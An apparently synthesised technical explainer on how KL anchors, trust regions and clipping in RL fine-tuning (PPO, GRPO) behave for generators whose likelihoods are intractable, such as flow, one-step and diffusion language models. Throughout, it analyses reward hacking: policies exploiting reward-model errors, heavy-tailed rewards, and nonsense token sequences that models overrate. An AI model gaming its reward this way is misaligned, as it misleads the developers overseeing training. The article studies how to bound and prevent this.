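# What KL anchoring and trust regions guarantee when policy likelihoods are intractable

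## What are KL anchors and trust regions, and why do they need likelihoods?

KL anchors and trust regions limit how much a generative model changes during fine-tuning by reinforcement learning (RL). The anchor keeps the model close to the version that existed before RL began, and the trust region keeps each round of updates small. Both depend on the probability of a given output, which an ordinary language model provides with little extra computation. Image and video generators, many robot controllers and a newer family of language models do not provide this probability in usable form, and developers now train them with RL as well.

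### Fine-tuning against a reward

RL treats the generator as a policy, which is a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over outputs $y$ given a prompt $x$, where $\theta$ is the network's weights. In robotics, $x$ is the robot's state and $y$ is an action, but the mathematics is the same. In each round of training, the current policy produces a batch of outputs, a reward function scores them, and an optimiser shifts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The scores often come from a reward model, a second network that learns from human comparisons which outputs people prefer. For mathematics or code, a program can check the answer instead.

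A raw score is hard to use by itself, because an easy prompt earns high scores whatever the policy does. What matters is the advantage, meaning how much better an output did than the policy usually does on that prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), estimates it by drawing a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt and comparing their rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$:

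$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s_R}.$$

Here $\bar R$ is the group's average reward and $s_R$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. Four outputs with rewards 0, 0, 1 and 1 get advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1. Training makes the first two less likely and the last two more likely.

The reward model, however, is only a proxy for what people want. Push the policy hard enough toward high proxy scores and it finds outputs that the reward model overrates, a failure known as overoptimisation or reward hacking. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe the usual pattern: as the policy moves away from its starting point, the true reward first rises like the square root of the distance (measured in KL divergence, defined below), then stalls or falls. In their simplified model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent normal draws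 with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy with a KL budget of $K$, whose reward model learned from $M$ comparisons, can then gain at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log(pM)$, further drift raises the ceiling no more and only exposes the policy to the proxy's errors. The logarithm makes this a tight limit, since a thousand times more preference data justifies only about seven extra units of KL. The predicted shape fitted their experiments closely ($R^2$ of 97 to 99%), with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for human judges and much smaller models as proxies.

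That is a good reason to limit drift, but a weaker reason to choose any particular method. In the experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL distance but did not measurably raise the true reward. Training without the penalty and stopping at the same KL distance would have achieved about the same true reward. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report of a large open language model, recommends a weak penalty or none in some domains, such as mathematics. This is plausibly because a rule that checks answers leaves less to exploit than a learned reward model.

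### Measuring how far a policy has moved

For text, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is a plain probability. Images and robot actions vary continuously, so there it is a density: probability per unit of volume around $y$. "Likelihood" covers both. The simplest comparison between two policies is the likelihood ratio at one output,

$$\rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)},$$

which equals 1 where nothing has changed and 2 where the new policy has become twice as likely to produce $y$.

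The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of such a ratio over outputs of the first policy. With the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the frozen starting model, in second place it reads

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

It is zero only when the two policies agree, and it grows quickly when the trained policy favours outputs that the reference considered very unlikely. Total variation (TV) is the largest gap between the probabilities that two policies give to any one event, so it runs from 0 to 1. It too is an average over likelihood ratios:

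$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi_{\text{old}},\pi_\theta)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big|\rho(y)-1\big|.$$

If a policy with two possible outputs moves from 50/50 to 90/10, the ratios of new to old probabilities are 1.8 and 0.2, and the total variation is 0.4. The KL divergence from the new policy to the old is about 0.37, but the reverse is about 0.51, so the order of the arguments matters. By Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV}^2\le\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}$ (here 0.16 against 0.18), a limit on KL also limits total variation.

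### The two safeguards

The anchor enters as a penalty on the reward:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\big(\underbrace{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}_{\text{density of the policy}}-\underbrace{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}_{\text{density of the reference}}\big)\Big].$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalized. We can estimate the outer average for any generator by drawing outputs and taking the mean. The expression inside the brackets is harder to compute because it requires two densities for each output, and a model that can generate a picture cannot necessarily compute how probable that picture was.

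The trust region solves another problem. Generating outputs is expensive, so developers take several optimisation steps on each batch, and after the first step the data come from a policy that no longer exists. Weighting each advantage by the likelihood ratio corrects for this as long as the new policy stays close to the old one. An early method, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), therefore capped the average KL divergence between the two. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the cap with a simpler device, clipping:

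$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\min\big(\rho\,\hat A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big)\Big],\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\ \leftarrow\ \text{density of the policy}}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\ \leftarrow\ \text{density of the old policy}}.$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, making an output with a positive advantage more likely improves the objective until the output is 1.2 times as likely as it was under the old policy; past that point the objective is flat. For an output with a negative advantage, the objective goes flat once the ratio falls to 0.8. Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio further, but it doesn't guarantee that the ratio stays in this range, because all outputs share the same weights and an update meant for one can push another outside it. Clipping still worked well on seven simulated robot tasks. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)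 averaged 0.82 with clipping, 0.74 with the best KL penalty and −0.39 with no limit, on a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1.

Clipping limits policy change only roughly, even when every probability is exact. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that clipping tests $|\rho-1|$ at one sampled output, which is a single-sample estimate of the total variation, up to a constant. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this goes wrong. If a rare token (a word or piece of a word) goes from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although its probability has risen by less than 0.01. A token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81 and isn't clipped, although its probability has dropped by 0.19.

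GRPO combines both safeguards in one objective by subtracting $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from PPO's clipped term. It therefore needs the density of every output under the current policy, the old policy and the reference policy.

| | KL anchor | Trust region |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the policy with | the frozen reference | the policy that generated the batch |
| Covers | total drift over training | one round of updates |
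| Protects against | exploiting errors in the reward | overreaching on outdated data |
| Densities needed | $\pi_\theta$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | $\pi_\theta$, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ |

Small policy changes can accumulate even when a trust region constrains each update. An output that becomes 1.2 times as likely in each of ten rounds stays within the clipping range each time but ends up about six times as likely as at the start. A KL anchor discourages this drift, but it allows a large change in a single update as long as the resulting policy is close to the reference.

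You can't always tell from a term's name whether it acts as an anchor or a trust region. The GRPO baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) has a KL penalty that looks like an anchor but works as a trust region, because it penalizes divergence from the policy that generated the latest batch. The iterative algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* resets the reference to the current policy at the start of each outer iteration, so its penalty limits drift within an iteration, but the distance from the original model can keep growing.

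### What a density costs, generator by generator

An ordinary language model is autoregressive, meaning that it draws each token from a distribution that depends on everything before it. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, which the network can compute in one pass over the finished text. PPO and GRPO are therefore well suited to such models, though Qi and colleagues show that sampling and training software can give somewhat different probabilities for the same weights.

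Diffusion and flow models start from random noise and turn it into an image, a video or an action through many small steps. The deterministic version follows an ordinary differential equation (ODE). It takes a draw of Gaussian noise, $x_0$, and moves it between time 0 and time 1 by the rule

$$\dot x_t=v_\theta(x_t,t).$$

Here $\dot x_t$ is the rate of change of the point $x_t$, the network $v_\theta$ gives the point's direction and speed at each moment, and $x_1$ is the output. A computer approximates the path in short steps, typically 32 or 64 according to *FewStepRL* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026). Only the starting noise is random, so the same noise always yields the same image. The stochastic version, a stochastic differential equation (SDE), adds fresh Gaussian noise at every step. Each step then has a simple density, but many noisy paths can end at the same output, so the output's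 density is an integral over all of them.

For the ODE an exact formula does exist, the change of variables:

$$\log p_1(x_1)=\log p_0(x_0)-\int_0^1 \operatorname{div} v_\theta(x_t,t)\,dt.$$

To compute an output's likelihood, one runs the path backward to the noise that produced it, looks up the density of that noise, and corrects for how much the flow has spread neighbouring points apart. The divergence, $\operatorname{div} v_\theta$, is the rate of that spreading. Ai, He and colleagues (2025) report in *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* that each likelihood usually takes 100 to 1,000 network evaluations. Computing the divergence exactly also requires a separate backward pass through the network for every dimension of the output, and a 64 by 64 pixel colour image has 12,288 dimensions.

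Hutchinson's estimator replaces those passes with a single one along a random direction. The result is correct on average, and *Generative Models* (2026) calls the added noise negligible in practice. That may well be true for judging a model's average likelihood, but a likelihood ratio is more sensitive to noise because it exponentiates the difference of two log-densities. PPO's range of 0.8 to 1.2 corresponds to a difference between about −0.22 and +0.18, so an error of 1 in a log-density that may run to thousands exceeds the width of that whole range. Ai and colleagues also note that the estimator's variance grows at least in proportion to the number of dimensions. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) accordingly describes much of the research on training flow policies online as a search for tractable versions of PPO and GRPO.

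One-step generators drop the path and map noise to output in a single network call, $y=g_\theta(z)$. Few-step generators chain up to about four such calls, each covering a long stretch of the path. RL is used on these models too. *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (2026) tunes one-step image generators against a reward, including a six-billion-parameter model that surpasses its own 50-step base. One-step and few-step generators are the clearest case of an implicit generator, a model that one can sample but that gives no usable density for an output. Ordinary training does nothing to make $g_\theta$ invertible, so applying the change of variables would require finding every noise vector that leads to $y$ and computing the determinant of an enormous matrix at each. If $g_\theta$ maps the noise onto a lower-dimensional set within the output space, the outputs have no density at all, and a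 later section covers what this means for KL.

Ai and colleagues partly address this problem by training a few-step model with a second output that predicts the accumulated divergence. On small images, this yields likelihoods in a few model evaluations, but the likelihoods are themselves network predictions. Most few-step methods have no comparable way to compute likelihoods.

"Intractable" thus covers two different situations. An ODE flow has a well-defined density that takes too much computation to evaluate routinely, so a faster substitute can be checked against the true value on a few outputs. A one-step generator may not have a density at all, in which case there is no true value for a substitute to approximate.

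Diffusion language models are among those whose likelihoods take a lot of computation to calculate. They start with a response made entirely of mask symbols and fill in many positions at once over several passes. The LLaDA2.1 models, which have up to 100 billion parameters, can also overwrite tokens they have already placed (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026, *LLaDA2.1*). With random sampling, every finite text has a definite probability, but that probability is a sum over the vast number of filling orders that could produce the text. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026) explains that a single pass isn't enough to compute the likelihood either, because the network's internal representation of the text changes at every step. Developers often use an evidence lower bound (ELBO) instead, a computable quantity that never exceeds the true log-likelihood. Bie and colleagues compute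 the ratio between the new and old policies from their ELBOs, then clip it as PPO would clip the true ratio.

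## What do these limits guarantee when likelihoods are exact?

An ordinary language model can compute every probability that a KL anchor or a trust region needs, so this case gives the strongest guarantees either safeguard can offer. Those guarantees are still narrow, and a method that replaces the likelihood has the same gaps, plus any it introduces.

### The policy that an anchor aims for

Fix a prompt, and write $p$ for the reference policy and $q$ for the policy in training. The anchored objective is $\mathbb{E}_q[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. Its maximiser has a closed form, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, call an exponentially tilted distribution:

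$$q^*(y)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big].$$

To see why, solve this for $\log p$ and substitute it into the KL term. The reward cancels, leaving

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*).$$

Only the last term depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q=q^*$. If a policy scores $\delta$ below the maximum, its KL divergence from $q^*$ is therefore exactly $\delta/\beta$.

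The tilted policy can produce only outputs that the reference can produce. For any two such outputs, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the relative odds by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 when $\beta=1$ and 22,000 when $\beta=0.1$. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, then the normalizing constant satisfies $Z\ge1$, so the tilted policy makes no output more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference does.

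Real training stops short of the optimum, but a weaker guarantee still holds. Any policy that scores at least as well as the reference on the anchored objective satisfies $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\le R/\beta$, because otherwise the penalty would exceed $R$, the largest possible gain in reward. With a pass-or-fail reward ($R=1$) and $\beta=0.1$, the KL is at most 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

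### What a KL limit says about rare outputs

Let $A$ be a set of outputs that nobody wants, such as replies that leak a password. Sorting all outputs into just two bins, inside $A$ and outside it, can only lower the KL divergence. Hence

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\ \ge\ q(A)\log\frac{q(A)}{p(A)}+\big(1-q(A)\big)\log\frac{1-q(A)}{1-p(A)}.$$

The terms that involve only $q(A)$ add up to no less than $-\log 2$, and the term with $1-p(A)$ is never negative. Dropping the latter and rearranging gives the event bound:

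$$q(A)\ \le\ \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\log 2}{\log\big(1/p(A)\big)}.$$

For an event $A$ with a probability of one in a million under the reference, solving the two-bin inequality gives the exact maximum probability that a policy can assign to $A$. A policy reaches this maximum by changing only the total probability of $A$ and keeping the relative odds within each bin the same.

| KL from the reference (nats) | Event bound on $q(A)$ | Exact maximum of $q(A)$ |
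|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 12.3% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 41% | 41% |
| 10 | 77% | 76% |

Raising the probability of a rare output from one in a million to one in a hundred requires only about 0.08 nats of KL divergence. A service that answers a million prompts a day would go from roughly one such reply a day to 10,000, while its measured KL would barely change. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the KL needed to produce a rare output a fraction $\alpha$ of the time as approximately $\alpha\log(\alpha/p)$, where $p$ is the output's original probability. This grows only logarithmically as the output gets rarer, so raising even a one-in-a-trillion output to 1% requires just 0.22 nats.

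The 10-nat cap derived above barely constrains the probability of the event in the last row. The exact optimum would keep that probability below 2.3%, because it limits the likelihood ratio of every output. Knowing that training has reached the tilted policy is therefore much more informative than knowing its KL divergence.

Averaging over prompts weakens the limit again. The mean can be 0.08 nats when the policy has not drifted at all on 99% of prompts but has drifted by 8 nats on the other 1%. On that 1%, the one-in-a-million event could make up 63% of replies.

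The anchor constrains common behaviour better than rare behaviour. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL budget of 0.08 nats keeps the total variation distance at or below 0.2, so the average of any score between 0 and 1 can move by at most 0.2. The anchor keeps bad outputs rare only if the budget is small compared with $\log(1/p(A))$, and even then their probability could reach a few per cent.

### What one update can promise

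The theory of trust regions asks whether an update will improve the policy at all. For a policy that acts over many steps, the difficulty is that a new policy reaches new states, about which the old data say little. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, start from an estimate $L(\pi_{\text{new}})$ of the new policy's return that pretends it will visit the same states as the old one. They then bound the error of that pretence:

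$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}})\ \ge\ L(\pi_{\text{new}})-\frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2,\qquad \alpha=\max_s\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s),\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the true expected return, $\gamma$ is the per-step discount factor, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. Pinsker's inequality lets us replace $\alpha^2$ with half the largest KL divergence. Cai and colleagues extend the result to other $f$-divergences, which average a function of the likelihood ratio and include KL and total variation, with a different constant for each.

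The maximum is over all states, including those that training never reached, and the advantages must be bounded and known exactly. Even under these assumptions, the bound guarantees improvement only for tiny steps. A policy within total variation $\alpha$ of the old one can raise $L$ by at most $2\alpha\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and the error term is at least as large as that gain unless $\alpha<(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, no action distribution may change by more than about 0.5%. Enforcing this through KL would require a limit of about 0.00005 nats at every state.

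Schulman, Levine and colleagues acknowledged that the theoretical penalty would make steps very small. Their practical algorithm instead limits the KL divergence averaged over visited states, with the size of the limit as a hyperparameter. Later work partly closed the gap between the theory and this algorithm. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) proved an improvement bound that penalises the average divergence instead of the maximum, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) used such a bound to derive how much worse a single trust-region update can make the policy. This is weaker than a guarantee of improvement, but it applies to the algorithm people actually run.

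If the whole output counts as one action, as when a chatbot writes a single reply or a generator draws a single image, there are no later states. Then $\gamma=0$, the error term disappears and $L$ is exact, leaving only sampling error. The variance of the likelihood ratio under the old policy equals the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2(\pi_{\text{new}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})$, so when the policies differ too much, a few outputs with huge weights dominate the estimate. The error term returns for a generator that takes many noisy steps, which a later section covers.

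### Why small steps do not add up to an anchor

Suppose each update changes the policy by at most 0.001 nats of KL divergence. By Pinsker's inequality, each update then changes it by at most $\sqrt{0.0005}\approx0.0224$ in total variation. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so after $n$ updates the policy is within $0.0224n$ of where it began. Total variation cannot exceed 1, so the bound no longer restricts the policy after 45 updates, and training runs often last for hundreds.

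A vacuous bound doesn't prove that the policy has drifted, since the steps may cancel. For a robot action drawn from a normal distribution with fixed unit variance, a limit of 0.001 nats per update allows the mean to shift by 0.045. If 45 such shifts go in random directions, the expected KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.045 nats. If they all go in the same direction, it reaches 2 nats and the total variation is 0.69. KL then grows with the square of the number of updates, so 900 updates would take it to 810 nats. A reward that consistently favours one kind of output, flawed or not, pushes the updates in the same direction.

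The two limits also take the KL divergence in opposite orders. TRPO's constraint puts the old policy first, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}})$, which can stay small even when the new policy starts producing text that the old policy almost never produced. If the old policy gives a long text a log-probability of −10,000, raising that text's probability to 0.1% adds about 0.001 nats in TRPO's order and about 10 nats in the anchor's. One step that TRPO permits can therefore use up an anchor's entire KL limit.

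### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

All of this assumes that the reward measures true quality. Kwa and colleagues study the case where the reward is true quality plus an error, and show that what a KL anchor achieves depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution has a heavy tail if its probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$. They prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

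The construction moves a probability of $c/t$ onto outputs with rewards above $t$. This raises the average reward by about $c$ or more, with a KL divergence of roughly $(c/t)\log(1/P(r>t))$. Suppose rewards exceed $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, and take $c=10$. The divergence is 0.15 nats at $t=1{,}000$ and 0.0003 nats at $t=1{,}000{,}000$, so the same gain requires less divergence when the outputs are more extreme. With a light tail of $e^{-t}$, it requires about 10 nats at either threshold. A heavy tail also makes the tilted optimum's normalising constant $Z$ infinite, and the anchored objective then has no maximum for any $\beta$.

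If true quality is light-tailed, it must return to the reference policy's level as the KL divergence goes to zero. The policy then receives an enormous reward for outputs that are on average no better than the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the maxim that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They also prove that if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the true quality of the optimal policy grows without bound as $\beta$ shrinks.

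Their measurements suggest that ordinary reward models produce light-tailed scores, which is the favourable case. Scores from two open models looked roughly normal in most tests, including one on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. An adversarial search for high-scoring token sequences found only very improbable ones. Producing the best of them 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

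That is reassuring about tails, but the independence assumption is less likely to hold. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, yet optimisation yields no gain because the error varies only among mediocre outputs. They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why earlier experiments found overoptimisation at all. Their theorem also proves only that the harmful low-KL policies exist, and training may never find them.

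Bounding the reward removes the strict form of the problem, since the average of a reward between 0 and $R$ can rise by at most $R\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Reward models that process texts of limited length already have bounded rewards, but a bound far out in the tail helps little. Clipping the reward to a narrow range can distort the goal. For example, Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to avoid huge losses.

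Zhang, Li and colleagues reply by changing the divergence. They use the Rényi divergence of order $a>1$,

$$D_a(q\,\|\,p)=\frac{1}{a-1}\log\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^{a}\right],$$

which approaches KL as $a\to1$ and equals $\log(1+\chi^2)$ at $a=2$. Powers of the likelihood ratio make rare outputs expensive. The event that went from one in a million to one in a hundred for 0.08 nats of KL has a chi-squared divergence of about 100. For order 2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the gain directly:

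$$\mathbb{E}_q[r]-\mathbb{E}_p[r]\ \le\ \sigma_p(r)\,\sqrt{\chi^2(q\,\|\,p)},$$

where $\sigma_p(r)$ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference. A heavy tail with finite variance can no longer produce a large gain at negligible divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove a finite limit for every order above 1, provided that the tail falls at least as fast as $e^{-(t/K)^\theta}$ for some positive $K$ and $\theta$. This covers many heavy tails but excludes power laws such as $t^{-3}$, and the limit doesn't shrink to zero with the divergence.

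They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model against a small reward model. To create heavy tails without changing the ranking of outputs, they raised the reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power. The score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. All runs used the same penalty coefficient, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty.

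In a second experiment, the policy could send raw token sequences to an unmodified reward model and search for nonsense that the reward model overrates. Heavy tails then appeared under KL regularisation without any artificial transformation, and Rényi penalties reduced them. The earlier finding of light tails on ordinary text therefore doesn't guarantee light tails on the outputs that RL will find. KL is still the penalty in most implementations as of 2026, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method.

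### Limits on visited states

The usual anchor has a second weakness when a policy acts repeatedly. It compares action probabilities state by state, but small changes in action can lead to very different states. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates this with a simulated diabetes patient. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference at each step stays close to it in its actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

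They propose to limit the occupancy measure instead, meaning the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each combination of state and action. Their guarantee assumes that the proxy reward $\tilde R$ has a correlation of $c>0$ with the true reward $R$ over the situations that the reference visits. Write $\Delta$ and $\tilde\Delta$ for the policy's gains over the reference in true and proxy reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the reference. Then

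$$\Delta\ \ge\ \frac1c\Big(\tilde\Delta-\sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})}\Big),$$

where $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ are the two occupancy measures. The bound holds only if the policy avoids every state and action that the reference never reaches.

This test is demanding, and many policies that improve the true reward will fail it. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as before, $\tilde\Delta$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. With a correlation of 0.6, the right-hand side is positive only if the policy achieves more than 80% of the largest proxy gain possible at that divergence.

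Laidlaw and colleagues compared the options in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty coefficient for each method.

| Limit toward the reference | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chat | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy itself | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
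| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

Any limit beats none by a wide margin. In the glucose task, limiting visited states instead of actions mattered more than the choice of divergence. Limiting actions brought almost no improvement over the reference in either the glucose or the pandemic task. Chi-squared made a large difference only in the gridworld. In chat, its lead of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation between KL runs (0.27). Choosing the best coefficient required the true reward, which a developer would not have.

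The chat column has gaps because a single reply has no later states, so limits on actions and on occupancy coincide. The two limits differ once a model holds a long conversation or uses tools. Even with exact action probabilities, no formula gives the occupancy ratio, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a classifier trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. The stronger guarantee therefore depends on a quantity learned from samples.

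Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that this worst-case guarantee is weak. They train against the least favourable true reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy, which leads to

$$\Delta\ \ge\ c\,\tilde\Delta-\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})-\tilde\Delta^2}.$$

For $c=0.6$, $\chi^2=1$ and $\tilde\Delta=0.5$, this limits the possible loss to 0.39 standard deviations, compared with 0.5 under the earlier bound. Their policies also had better worst-case returns in five environments. But both bounds turn positive at the same point, $\tilde\Delta^2=(1-c^2)\chi^2$, so the new one mainly limits the possible loss more tightly and doesn't certify any additional policies as improvements.

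### Clipping that never acts

The last failure can occur even when the reward has no flaw. PPO and GRPO compute the likelihood ratio before each optimisation step. If training takes only one step per batch, the policy is still the one that generated the data when the ratio is computed, so every ratio equals 1 and clipping places no limit on the size of the step.

*Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (Zhang, Kim et al., 2026) tested this on an arithmetic puzzle with a 3-billion-parameter language model. GRPO trained stably with two updates per batch, but with one update the reward improved at first and then collapsed within 800 steps, while the policy moved far from the reference. Even with a KL anchor with a coefficient of 0.001, the reward crashed to zero around step 900.

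The evidence against anchors is weak here, because they tried only that one small coefficient. In a related method without ratios or clipping, a sufficiently strong KL penalty did prevent collapse. Clipping isn't always necessary either. A GRPO variant that doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation stayed stable without it for 300 steps at two updates per batch, and ended with a reward of 0.73, compared with 0.74 with clipping. Zhang, Kim and colleagues attribute this to smaller updates, which suggests that step size matters more than the method used to limit it.

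The proposed remedy drops responses to which the current policy gives an average token probability above about 0.86. A fixed change in probability increases KL more when the starting probability is close to 0 or 1, so updates on these responses disturb the policy most. The method trained stably with one update per batch and needs no old-policy probabilities. It still needs the current policy's likelihood, so it cannot be used with an implicit generator.

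Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* that language-model training is typically off-policy, because developers split batches across several updates and because sampling and training software don't match numerically. Splitting batches lets clipping take effect, since earlier updates move the ratios away from 1. The numerical mismatch also moves the ratios, but it is a poor basis for clipping because it is unrelated to the coming update. In either case, the ratio measures only movement that has already happened, so clipping doesn't check the final step on each batch.

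## What happens to KL as a generator becomes deterministic?

The guarantees so far assume that both policies' likelihoods exist and are tractable. Taking randomness out of a generator's sampling can break this assumption in three ways. The output density may exist but be intractable. The outputs may lie on a thin set where the reference's outputs never fall, which makes the KL divergence infinite. Or a sampling step may be deterministic given its input, which leaves no likelihood ratio. One generator can have several of these problems at once.

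### A density that costs too much

The KL divergence between two ODE flows can be finite, but computing it requires the divergence integral from the change-of-variables formula. In *JKO-GRPO*, a method for fine-tuning robot policies, Kwon, Bai and colleagues (2026) rule out this integral as too computationally demanding for policy-gradient training.

*Truncated Rectified Flow Policy for Reinforcement Learning with One-Step Sampling* (Zhou, Yang and Li, 2026) leaves out the integral. Its policy takes several deterministic steps and then a few noisy ones. It scores an action by multiplying the density of the starting noise by the densities of the noisy steps, ignoring how much the deterministic steps stretch or compress space. If those steps halved every distance in a six-dimensional action space, they would multiply the density by 64, so the log of the score would be about 4.2 nats too low.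 This error cancels in a likelihood ratio only if both policies compress space equally.

### Outputs on a thin set

A one-step generator that turns 512 random numbers into an image of 12,288 numbers can only produce images on a surface of at most 512 dimensions, which has no volume in the space of all images. An update moves that surface slightly, and the old and new surfaces typically don't intersect, just as two threads strung at random across a room almost never touch. When they don't intersect, the old policy could not have produced any of the new policy's images.

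*From GAN to WGAN* (2019) gives the example of two distributions, each spread evenly along one of two parallel line segments a distance $\theta$ apart. The KL divergence between them is infinite in both directions whenever $\theta$ is not zero. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) states the general rule that the divergence from one thin distribution to another is infinite unless the second one's support (the set where it can produce outputs) contains the first one's. The divergence is also infinite in both directions between a thin distribution and one that fills the whole space.

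An infinite penalty is useless for training because it is the same for an invisible change of colour as for a completely different picture. Bounded measures don't help either. In the example of the two segments, total variation is 1 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded relative of KL, is $\log 2$ for every nonzero gap $\theta$. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. In this example it equals $\theta$, so it shrinks smoothly to zero as the gap closes.

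Confining outputs to a thin set makes the KL between two policies infinite only when the policies occupy different sets. Lin and colleagues, for example, train image generators in a 65,536-dimensional compressed space and pass every result through the same decoder. The decoded images lie on a thin set in pixel space, but both policies share that set, so their KL in the compressed space can still be finite.

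### A step with no randomness

To apply PPO or GRPO to a flow model, developers usually treat each sampling step as an action, so the policy is the distribution of the next state given the current one. If the step is deterministic, this distribution puts all its probability on a single state (a point mass). *CrystalGRPO* (2026), which tunes a generator of crystal structures, cites the lack of usable step probabilities as one reason to add noise.

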